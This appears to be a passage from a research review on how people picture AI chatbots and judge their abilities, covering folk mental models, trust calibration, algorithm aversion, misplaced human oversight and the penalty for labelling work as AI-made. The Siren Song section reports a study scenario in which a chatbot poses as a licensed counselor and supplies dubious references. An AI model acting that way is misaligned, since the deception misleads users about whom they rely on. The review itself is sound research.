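People who think of a chatbot as a database, which returns only what somebody put into it, have good reason to believe that it cannot create anything. They will expect it to be reliable on well-documented facts and weaker on obscure or recent ones, which is roughly right. They will also expect it to return nothing when it has no entry. That expectation is badly wrong, because a language model without the relevant information may invent a fluent answer. One participant in the manipulation study often got links from ChatGPT whose content did not match its answers.

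The database model has become more accurate in one respect, because many products now fetch documents before they answer. Lin cites PaperQA2, which finds and reads whole scientific papers. Its precision was 85.2% on a test of questions about the scientific literature, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had internet access and up to a week per set of questions. But a language model still writes the answer in such systems, and it can misreport what the documents contain.

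Someone who thinks of AI as a database, and so blames errors on bad entries, might ask companies to correct mistakes, keep the information current and show their sources. These requests are sensible, but they do not cover how the system composes its reply, including whether it slants the answer. A participant in the manipulation study, who rated her own knowledge of AI at 2 out of 5, regarded a potentially biased suggestion as "objective fact" that left no room for deception. Mishra suspects that thinking of AI as a database leads to unwarranted trust in general. That is plausible, but Mishra did not compare how much people with different mental models trusted the answers.

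The privacy interviews in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* provide more direct evidence that a folk model can hide a risk from users. Language models can memorize parts of their training data and reproduce them. Ten of the 19 participants thought what they typed might be used for training. Eight thought the company used it only to judge or index the quality of answers, and they found it harder to imagine that their words could resurface. One participant could not see how the zip code in her prompt might turn up in a future response.

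Most participants had never heard that they could opt out of training. Once they knew, many wanted to, including some who were not worried. One said that nothing bad was going to happen but that she would like "the peace of mind". She seems to have wanted control because she learned it was available, rather than because of any belief about what the system could do.

### "It follows a script"

On the script model, a chatbot cannot surprise its makers, act unprompted or say anything that nobody approved. The script model fits telephone menus, simple customer-service bots and ELIZA. It also fits some parts of current products, such as the filters Lin describes in the official app for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which sit outside the AI model and interrupt or overwrite replies on politically sensitive topics. But the script model cannot explain how a chatbot answers a question that nobody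 has asked before.

Someone who thinks AI answers come from a script might be content with a review before release and liability for whoever wrote a bad line. Liability can still work without a script, but reviewers would have no finished list of answers to read. Developers also cannot always fix a fault by deleting a line. They have to test the system on samples of what it might be asked and keep monitoring it after release.

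Even when a program does follow rules, the people around it may supervise it badly. In *Socio-cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse*, Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues (2021) discuss a 2017 United Airlines flight on which software chose a passenger to remove. No staff questioned the choice, and the passenger suffered a concussion and lost a tooth when he was dragged off. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that staff assumed the software was rational and unbiased, although its rules took no account of how the situation might escalate. They concede that a rigid corporate hierarchy could also explain what happened. Knowing that a program follows rules doesn't show that the rules cover the case at hand.

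### "It only predicts the next word"

The idea that a chatbot works by predicting text is the most accurate of the common mental models. A language model takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The loop does not by itself check the output against the world, so people who hold this idea are right to expect that a chatbot can be fluent and wrong, and that rewording a question may change the answer.

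Learning how language models generate text may also make people more careful. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, some participants watched a video explaining this process, then saw answers from a fictitious system. They agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% among all participants, and were no more suspicious than others of consistent answers. The benefit was limited to contradictions, which people could see in the text itself. Participants as a whole agreed with false answers at least as often as true ones.

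"Predicts the next word" describes the form of an AI system's output and the first stage of its training, but not what the system computes to make the prediction. People are therefore mistaken when they conclude that a system that "only" predicts the next word could never reason, do mathematics or write anything original. To continue "the square root of 1,764 is" correctly, a system must either have memorized the answer or work it out, and working it out is the only dependable method for a number absent from its training data. Similarly, we can't judge how good a chess player's next move will be from the fact that the player chooses only one move at a time.

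The point can be put mathematically. The probability of any text of *n* words equals a product of next-word probabilities:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second word given the first. The equation holds for any text, including shopping lists and proofs, so writing one word at a time does not by itself prevent a system from writing any particular text. But the equation does not show that any actual system gets the probabilities right. Size, training and available computing power limit real systems, and people have to find those limits by testing.

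Two further facts weaken the inference. After the first stage, developers train models on examples of good answers and on people's preferences among answers, so a finished chatbot no longer simply guesses how some text from the internet would continue. Developers also connect models to other software. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model that could query genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

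People who call a next-word predictor a "stochastic parrot", a phrase for a system that stitches words together without reference to meaning, may be right that it has no inward understanding and still be wrong about what it can do. Lin believes that current models lack human-like understanding and consciousness but have a good deal of "functional" understanding, meaning that they can use information appropriately across tasks.

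Even official rules conflate the two ideas. Lin quotes policies from the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science (APS) stating that AI systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". These policies turn a belief about AI's limits into a rule, and it would be better if they named the tasks at which the systems are unreliable. Lin also objects to an APS warning that language models can produce text that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible. This objection is less convincing, because language models can produce such text.

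To someone who thinks of AI as a next-word predictor, the obvious safeguard is a person who checks the text before anybody relies on it. That works for an essay or a summary if the checker has time, but it is not enough when software carries out what the model writes. The text may be an instruction to send an email or delete a file, and the software will have done it by the time anyone reads the text. People who think of AI as only a text generator may see no reason to limit what it is allowed to do.

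### "It thinks like a person"

The Searchlight poll did not offer this answer, so it cannot show how many people would have picked it. Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, reports that 49% of American users of language models consider the models smarter than themselves. But someone can say the same of a chess program without believing that it thinks like a person. The interviews are more revealing. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react to nonsensical replies. Users with a computing background or long experience saw an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord, and found the reply uncanny and frightening.

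Someone who holds the person model may expect a chatbot to have human strengths and limits. They may expect one that is good at one thing to be good at related things, to mean what it says, and to remember being corrected. These expectations work fairly well in ordinary conversation, because developers train chatbots to respond to instructions, tone and context much as a helpful person would. But they can be wrong, for example about memory. Lin explains that what a model learned in training stays fixed while people use it, that the current conversation is available only up to a certain length, and that the company may keep logs or user profiles elsewhere. The company may therefore still have a record of a secret that the chatbot can no longer access.

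If AI is like a person, it seems natural to supervise it like an employee, by giving it instructions, judging its character and blaming it when it misbehaves. In one scenario in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, a chatbot posed as a licensed counselor, and 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. In another, a chatbot supplied dubious academic references, and 13 blamed the model while 11 blamed the company. The same 34 people responded to both scenarios, so some evidently saw the chatbot as a product in one and as a culprit in the other. Blaming the model may draw attention away from the company, which, unlike the model, can pay compensation and change the chatbot's design.

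### Where the models come from

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, asked focus groups how chatbots work. Participants explained them by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chats, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. The terms alone can mislead, because "learning" suggests that a chatbot, like a pupil, keeps learning from every conversation.

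Many of these terms reach people through companies and the news. *Ask Me Anything!* (Bareis, 2026) traces the hype around chatbots to company websites, prominent figures in Silicon Valley and coverage in the *New York Times*. This shows which messages circulated, but not how readers interpreted them. Chen and colleagues' video experiment is better evidence of an effect because they assigned viewers at random. However, they measured beliefs immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. Few people seem to seek out longer explanations. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a month of browsing and found that about six in ten people visited a search page with an AI-generated summary, while visits to more in-depth content about AI were relatively rare.

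There is little evidence on how fiction shapes people's ideas of how AI works. Only a small minority in the Pew survey thought first of robots and science fiction. Even for them, the association doesn't show how they think AI works, since someone who thinks first of a film robot may still believe that ChatGPT looks things up.

Product design probably matters more. An AI summary at the top of a search page looks like a search result, which would encourage the database model. A chat window encourages the person model, and In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes how a few natural-sounding replies can be enough to trigger the habits people use with each other. Small details can matter too. One participant in the privacy interviews thought GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that works inside a programmer's editor, was safer than ChatGPT because it was "offline", although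 it actually sent data to the cloud.

People learn less about how AI works from using it than one might expect. In the Searchlight poll, 27% of regular users chose the next-word answer and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. This makes sense, since a correct answer looks the same on the screen whether the system retrieved it or composed it. People learn more from failures. Another participant in the privacy interviews typed a classmate's name into his editor, saw Copilot fill in the classmate's school ID, and then worried about what ChatGPT might memorize about him. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched the companion or tool video rated language models' cognitive abilities lower if they had first worked through eight questions with the fictitious system. But that system was wrong half the time and contradicted itself half the time,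 so a few sessions with a good one might have the opposite effect.

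## Learning experiments: how people judge AI's abilities from what they have seen

Someone who sees a chatbot get a sum wrong has to guess what else it is likely to get wrong. It may be bad at arithmetic, or unreliable in general, or it may have slipped once. Nobody can test an AI on everything they might use it for, so people rely on these guesses to decide whether to trust it and when to check its work. In experiments, researchers can control what each participant sees and compare their guesses with how the AI performs.

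### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people infer from what an AI got right or wrong where else it will succeed. They call this rule the human generalization function. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate for the original one. The change in the estimate shows how far they generalized from one question to the other. The survey did not name any model, so opinions about particular products had less influence.

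The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of tests for language models, on subjects such as law, mathematics and logical reasoning. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's beliefs, since few people think that knowledge of a television sitcom is related to skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore collected data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs in the next. This produced 18,972 examples. Because the researchers favored pairs likely to change beliefs, the data show how people generalize but not how often they do so in everyday life.

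People generalized in fairly consistent ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple formula that used only whether the AI's answer was right. Errors also seem to affect people's beliefs more than successes do. On random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a person would change their estimate after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one of the paper's examples, people barely raise their estimate of an AI's ability in chemistry when it answers a basic question about color correctly, but may lower it when the answer is wrong.

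The researchers also show how a more capable AI can mislead people more. Suppose one AI can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Users correctly conclude that the first AI is good only for arithmetic, but when they see the second do multivariable calculus, they assume it can do all of mathematics. If they have 100 questions of each kind, they give the first AI only the 100 arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. They give the second all 300, and it answers 200 correctly and 100 wrongly. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, these users are better off with the less capable AI.

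To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate how confident people would be in the answers of eight language models after seeing one other answer. A model earned *b* points for a right answer and α × (1 − *b*) points for a wrong one, where *b* is the person's confidence and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. The researchers then rescaled the average so that a perfect score was 1. A person should rely on the AI only when *b* is above α/(1 + α), which is 50% if α is 1 and 99% if α is 99.

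At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest (0.466). At the 99% threshold, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 lowest (0.379). GPT-4 had answered more of the initial questions correctly, which would have raised people's expectations for related questions, including ones it later got wrong.

This reversal has received more attention than the evidence justifies. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in wrong answers, and the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is one or two percentage points of confidence. The confidence figures are also BERT's predictions, since nobody in the study actually chose when to use these models, and people who use a chatbot for months see far more than one answer. GPT-4 is now several generations old. The argument about calculus holds for any AI whose abilities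 surprise people, but researchers have to measure again how much harm the surprises do for each new system.

### What one answer does to expectations

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people generalize from an AI's performance much as a teacher judges a pupil from a school test. On this account, people assume that each solver has a single level of ability and each task has a level of difficulty. They therefore treat solving a hard task as strong evidence of high ability, and failing an easy one as strong evidence of low ability.

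In an invented example, a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be a strong solver or a weak one. A strong solver gets 99% of easy items and 80% of hard items right, while a weak solver gets 60% of easy items and 10% of hard items right. Before seeing any of the AI's answers, the user averages the two cases and expects it to get about 80% of easy items and 45% of hard items right.

The AI then fails an easy item. Strong solvers do this 1% of the time and weak solvers 40% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the AI is strong falls from 50% to about 2%:

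P(strong | easy failure) = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.024

The expected success rate on hard items becomes 0.024 × 80% + 0.976 × 10%, or about 12%. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| What the user sees | Chance the AI is strong | Expected success on easy items | Expected success on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 80% | 45% |
| One easy success | 62% | 84% | 54% |
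| One hard success | 89% | 95% | 72% |
| One hard failure | 18% | 67% | 23% |
| One easy failure | 2% | 61% | 12% |

This reasoning works for a pupil, because someone who cannot add fractions probably cannot do calculus either. But if an AI's failures on easy items are unrelated to its success on hard ones, the user should have kept the estimate for hard items at 45%. Instead, the user saw one silly mistake and gave up on an AI that would have solved nearly half of the hard items.

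The rule can also make people too trusting. Seeing the AI succeed on one hard item raises the success rate they expect on easy items from about 80% to 95%. If success on hard items doesn't predict success on easy ones, users will expect errors on 5% of easy items when the actual rate is 20%.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

The reasoning in this example goes wrong only if people assume that tasks are as difficult for an AI as they are for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux call this assumption human projection. In their model, a task's perceived difficulty for the AI is λ × (its difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (its true difficulty for the AI), where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection).

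To test for it, they needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not reliably predict how well AI would do. They gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and measured each problem's difficulty for humans by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and did about as well on problems that most people failed as on problems that nearly everyone solved.

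They then asked 911 people to try some of the problems and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. The estimates fell from about 90% for the easiest problems to about 65% for the hardest, and were too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. Another group made the same estimates for a random person, and theirs fell twice as steeply. People therefore did not treat ChatGPT exactly like a human, possibly because they think machines are good at mathematics in general.

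About 800 participants also saw whether ChatGPT had solved one more problem, then revised their estimate of its chance of solving a hard one. In the paper's regression results, a success raised estimates by about 13 percentage points more if the problem was among the hardest than if it was among the easiest. A failure lowered them by about 5 points more if the problem was easy. The corresponding differences in the invented example are 18 and 11 points, so real people seem to follow the same rule less strongly. Participants were right to lower their estimates after a failure, because a failure is evidence about the AI's general ability. But for this model and these problems, they were wrong to consider how hard the failed problem was for humans.

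Participants had no way of knowing that, and it is sensible to assume at first that an unfamiliar solver struggles where people do. More worryingly, some people did not learn otherwise from experience. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems.

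Some participants dealt with an AI that had a name and appeared to type out its answers. In that group, 34% ended up giving the AI both kinds of problem, and 55% found the best policy. Among those who dealt with a plain "black box", 15% gave it both kinds of problem and 73% found the best policy. So most people learned, and presenting the AI as less like a person seems to have helped. But each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

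Projection can also apply to how strange a mistake looks. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents mistakes by Dewey, a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on the best brand of baby food both fail to answer the question, but a person might plausibly make the first mistake. Parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake lost considerably more trust, although other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw the stranger kind chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but it is understandable for a parent who knows little else about a chatbot to leave after seeing such a strange mistake.

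### Later evidence on easy mistakes

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found only partial support for projection in an experiment with a newer kind of task. In the experiment, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A random price decided whether a bid won, and winners paid that price instead of their bid, so participants had no reason to bid more or less than the chance was worth to them.

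More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid only slightly less than people who had seen errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25), and the difference could easily be due to chance. But participants expected AI to be less useful in general after seeing errors on easy diagrams than after seeing errors on hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after seeing five errors on easy diagrams than after seeing five on hard ones.

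The result may be weak because, unlike in the mathematics experiment, participants saw ten attempts and then a summary that included the error rate, so they had less need to guess the AI's overall ability from a single striking mistake. The averages may also hide some learning, since a participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for complex ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI with an unusual pattern of errors if they can see the pattern. Calculators, for example, are very good at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation, and people don't find this confusing.

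The pattern of a chatbot's errors is much harder to see. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes the errors of generative AI as often "local" and "opaque": a model can answer one question well and a very similar one badly, with equal confidence. Newer systems are still uneven. AI produced the proofs of late 2026, but its record on everyday research work is patchier. Someone who reasons as in the invented example would conclude from news of the proofs that AI can surely handle office paperwork without supervision.

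People are also slow to give up the idea that an AI has a single general ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they did not. This may seem to conflict with the finding by Vafa and colleagues that, for most pairs of questions, seeing an AI's answer to one did not change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that such findings could both be true if people assume a single ability within a field, or across related fields such as mathematics and physics, but do not extend it to literature.

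### Losing faith in an algorithm after it errs

People may also react more strongly to an error because a machine made it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the tendency to prefer human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. The algorithms it tested were statistical formulas, far simpler than today's AI. In one of its five studies, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first saw 15 of the formula's predictions with the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw how they had done, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether the formula's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

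The formula was more accurate than the participants, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to bet on it. The same thing happened when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where people made nearly twice as much error as the formula. It also happened when they chose between the formula and another person. Across the studies, 83% of those who saw both perform saw the formula do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a human make larger errors did not put people off the human as much.

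Some of this lost confidence was deserved. In the larger of the two airline studies, participants who had seen no predictions expected the formula to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen its predictions expected about 15, which was more realistic but still far above the true figure of 6. But they went wrong when comparing the formula with the human. Among people who thought the formula would get more states exactly right than they would, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. People who were equally confident in the formula and the human mostly chose the human.

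This aversion may stem partly from a belief about what machines cannot do. Participants thought the formula was better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. A machine that cannot learn will keep making the same error, while a person may not repeat it. This belief was roughly true of a fixed formula but is less true of an AI product whose developers keep changing it, although an individual user's correction may change nothing. Dietvorst and colleagues asked these questions only to explore possible explanations, so they did not test whether the belief caused the aversion.

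Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. People tended to follow advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought the same advice came from a person. The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues describe the 2015 result as a reaction to seeing an algorithm err, and participants in the 2015 studies who had not watched the formula were more confident in its predictions than in the human's. People seem to start with high expectations of algorithms and then lose faith in them quickly. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites other research in which people lost trust in an algorithm after an error, regardless of how serious it was, and excused the same error more readily in a human. It also notes that experts tend to be more averse to algorithms than other people are.

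The type of task also matters. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes to a computer's, and in which people who imagined being patients followed a doctor's advice about an operation more often than a computer's. These preferences may have less to do with accuracy than with a belief that machines lack feeling or moral sense, which a later section discusses.

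*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The study classes these rejections as algorithm aversion, but acknowledges that some participants may just have been confident in their first answer. People also ignore good advice from other people, so counting rejections cannot show that they object to the algorithm unless the study also tests the same advice from a human.

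Giving people a little control can overcome much of their reluctance to use an algorithm. In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This finding can help companies get people to use a good algorithm, but it also suggests a risk for oversight, because people might be satisfied with a power to adjust an AI's decisions that is too small to correct a serious error.

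### What the model knows and what users think it knows

When the AI is a chatbot, users can also judge it by how each answer sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tests how well this works. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which are a rough guide to whether its answer is right, but users normally do not see them. The researchers showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, asked how likely the answer was to be correct, and compared these estimates with the model's probabilities.

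The researchers looked for two gaps. The calibration gap concerns how closely confidence matches accuracy. If people are 80% confident in a set of answers but only 55% of the answers are right, their confidence is 25 percentage points too high. The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, someone who says "55%" about every answer from an AI that is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

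People did worse than the models on both. On multiple-choice questions they were usually overconfident. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, they would be more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models' own probabilities would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" made them less confident. Both gaps narrowed in cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence.

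The overconfidence is probably larger here than in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, and a participant who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have seemed too trusting. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are also old. People's difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones is more likely to persist, because it comes partly from not knowing the subject, and a better model's wrong answers may be no easier to spot.

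Matching the wording to the model's confidence also helps only if that confidence predicts accuracy. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* describes a study in which GPT-5's estimates of the difficulty of test questions had little to do with which ones it got right. Difficulty estimates differ from the probabilities Steyvers and colleagues used, but the result is a reason to check each new model before trusting its estimates of its own reliability.

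After rating an AI's answer to a multiple-choice question, participants gave their own. They agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. These are the most discouraging figures for anyone who hopes that human review will catch an AI's mistakes. Better wording helped participants see when an answer was doubtful, but their final answers were no more accurate because they did not know the right answer.

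### Misplaced oversight

These experiments suggest that the same person can trust AI too much on some tasks and too little on others, and will then put oversight in the wrong places. People who overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems also underestimated it on hard ones. If they had been checking its work, they would probably have checked the hard problems and accepted its answers to the easy ones.

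The success rates from the delegation experiment show how much harm that could do. Suppose an AI answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and gets 66 of each right, or 132 in all. A reviewer has time to redo 100 of them, and her answers replace the AI's. If she redoes the easy ones, she gets 78 right, and the total rises to 144. If she redoes the hard ones, she gets 23 right, and the total falls to 89. A reviewer who could see the AI's answers would often keep them, so the real loss would be smaller, but she would still be working on the questions where she could help least. Dreyfuss and Raux chose those problems to create this contrast, and in many kinds of work an AI does fail more often on cases that people find hard. But a rule that sends difficult cases to a human and leaves routine ones to the AI needs evidence that the AI does well on the routine ones.

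People can also demand the wrong amount of oversight. Someone who first saw an AI make a ridiculous mistake may want a human to check everything it does, while someone who first saw the same system do something brilliant may want no checks at all. None of these experiments asked participants what rules they wanted, so the link between their trust in AI and the oversight they would demand is an inference. It also applies only to people whose objections depend on how well AI performs. Others would refuse to change their minds for reasons of identity or morality, which the next section discusses.

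Where performance is the issue, the remedy is to reduce guesswork. Developers or regulators could publish an AI's error rates for each kind of task, so that users do not have to infer them from a few memorable answers. Reviewers could also check a random sample of the AI's work in addition to the cases that look difficult to them, because this will turn up errors where nobody expected any.

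## Studies of resistance: when new abilities do not change minds

Published error rates will persuade only people who are willing to change their minds about AI if it performs well. Suppose a magazine prints a short story written by an AI, and most readers love it. A reader who has long said that AI cannot write good fiction can react in four ways without becoming any keener on AI. She can doubt the evidence, perhaps because she suspects that an editor rewrote the story. She can judge the story more harshly, finding it hollow once she knows an AI wrote it. She can change her standard and say that good prose was never the important part of fiction. Or she can say the ability is irrelevant because she wants to read books by people, however well machines write.

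Any of these reactions can be reasonable or an excuse, and they call for different answers. A better demonstration may convince someone who doubts that AI wrote the story, but it won't persuade someone who accepts that AI wrote it and still wants a human author.

### Doubting the evidence

It is reasonable to doubt evidence when the people presenting it also selected it. Suppose a company releases a video of its AI repairing a piece of software. A viewer thinks the system is equally likely to be a good one, which succeeds in 90% of attempts, or a poor one, which succeeds in 10%. If the company made only one attempt, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the system is good from 50% to 90%. But if the company made 20 attempts and released the best, even a poor system would have produced at least one success 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20), and a good one would almost certainly have done so. The video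 then raises the chance that the system is good to only 53%:

P(good | best of 20) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.88) ≈ 0.53

A viewer can reasonably be unmoved by such a video, since it may have been selected from many failed attempts. Selection matters much less for a mathematical proof that a computer has checked step by step, because the proof is correct however many other attempts failed. Those failures still matter to someone who wants to know how reliably AI can produce proofs.

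Some critics accept the evidence of AI's abilities even though they seem to doubt it. *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must* (Glyph, 2026) asks readers not to reply with examples of cool things AI has done, because Glyph already grants that language models sometimes do impressive things. Glyph objects that generative AI probably makes people less productive overall. This is still a performance-based objection, because good measurements of average productivity could answer it, though a single success could not.

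People can also overlook evidence because they do not realize AI produced it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed an online test from 2024 in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and judged whether a human had made each one. The median participant got 60% right. Most also named a favorite, and 77% of them thought a human had made it, compared with 55% of the other participants judging the same pictures. The gap was still 22 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for how human each picture looked to everyone and how often each person answered "human". It was about the same whether a human or AI had made the favorite.

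Even people with a very low opinion of AI art often chose an AI-made favorite, usually without knowing it.

| | Most negative about AI art | Most positive about AI art |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI-made favorite | 47% | 60% |
| Of those, thought a human had made it | 80% | 56% |
| Judged correctly, across all pictures | 64% | 60% |

The group most negative about AI art was slightly better overall than the most positive group at telling AI pictures from human ones. Yet 47% of its members had an AI-made favorite, and only 20% of those recognized it as AI-made. Such mistakes may help a low opinion of AI art survive. If people credit human artists with most of the AI pictures they love, the pictures they recognize as AI-made will tend to be ones they like less, which will seem to confirm that AI art is poor.

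Chen, Zhu and Zheng suggest that people may treat their enjoyment of a work as evidence that a human made it. But people could also enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, and the test cannot rule this out because participants named their favorite only after judging all the pictures. The researchers therefore reanalyzed an experiment in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before judging who had written it. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in the chance that the reader thought a human wrote the poem, although the AI poems had higher ratings on average. But participants knew from the consent form that the study was about authorship, so they may have guessed the author before rating the poem.

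The percentages in the picture test should not be applied to AI art in general. The participants were mostly readers of one blog, and its author had removed AI pictures with obvious defects, such as malformed hands.

### Marking down the output

Researchers test whether people mark down work because AI made it by showing everyone the same work and varying only what they say about its maker. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four such experiments on art, with 1,708 participants in all. People liked the same artwork less, considered it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The label had a larger effect on people who believed more strongly that only humans can be creative.

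Millet and colleagues think these people were defending a threatened view of human uniqueness. They may be right, but the results could also reflect how people define creativity. Someone who thinks creativity means turning one's own experience into something new will rate an AI picture low on creativity, just as she would a beautiful sunset, even if she feels threatened by neither.

The evidence on writing changed as researchers ran more experiments. In March 2023, Raj, Berg and Seamans reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that telling people AI had produced a text had no meaningful effect on how they evaluated it. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, the same researchers reported 16 experiments on creative writing, run with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024, in which people consistently gave lower ratings when told that AI had produced the writing. The penalty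 averaged 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. This is a fairly small drop, equivalent to a story scoring about 4.7 instead of 5.0 on a seven-point scale.

The earliest of the 16 experiments used poems and gave mixed results. A later one used short prose pieces and showed a clear penalty. Raj and colleagues give several possible reasons for the difference, including the kind of writing, the better AI model they used later, and the fading novelty of ChatGPT. If novelty was the reason, the penalty could change again as people get used to AI writing.

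An AI label lowers ratings even when the writing is excellent. In one experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning short stories from competitions held between 2018 and 2022. Participants who thought an AI had written the story found it less appealing than those who thought a person had. The difference was just as large when the researchers said that a person had written it using AI.

Another experiment tested whether people mark down AI writing because they think AI is bad with emotions. Some of the 1,526 participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional capabilities, while others read about its cognitive capabilities or about quantum computers. In a pretest, the article on emotions had made people think AI was more emotionally capable, but in the experiment it did not noticeably reduce how much participants marked down AI writing. This suggests that telling people AI is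 more capable will not do much to make them like its stories. The result isn't conclusive, because a single article may change beliefs only slightly, and even a sample of this size could be too small to detect a modest reduction.

Raj and colleagues favor authenticity as the explanation for the penalty. In every experiment that measured it, people found the writing less authentic if they thought AI was involved, and this difference statistically accounted for the penalty. But people who dislike a story for some other reason may also call it inauthentic, so the statistics cannot establish which judgment came first.

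Similar experiments on empathy show more precisely what people think AI lacks. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In one, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that theirs came from another person. Across the studies, people found replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. They valued a supposedly human reply less if they suspected that AI had helped with it.

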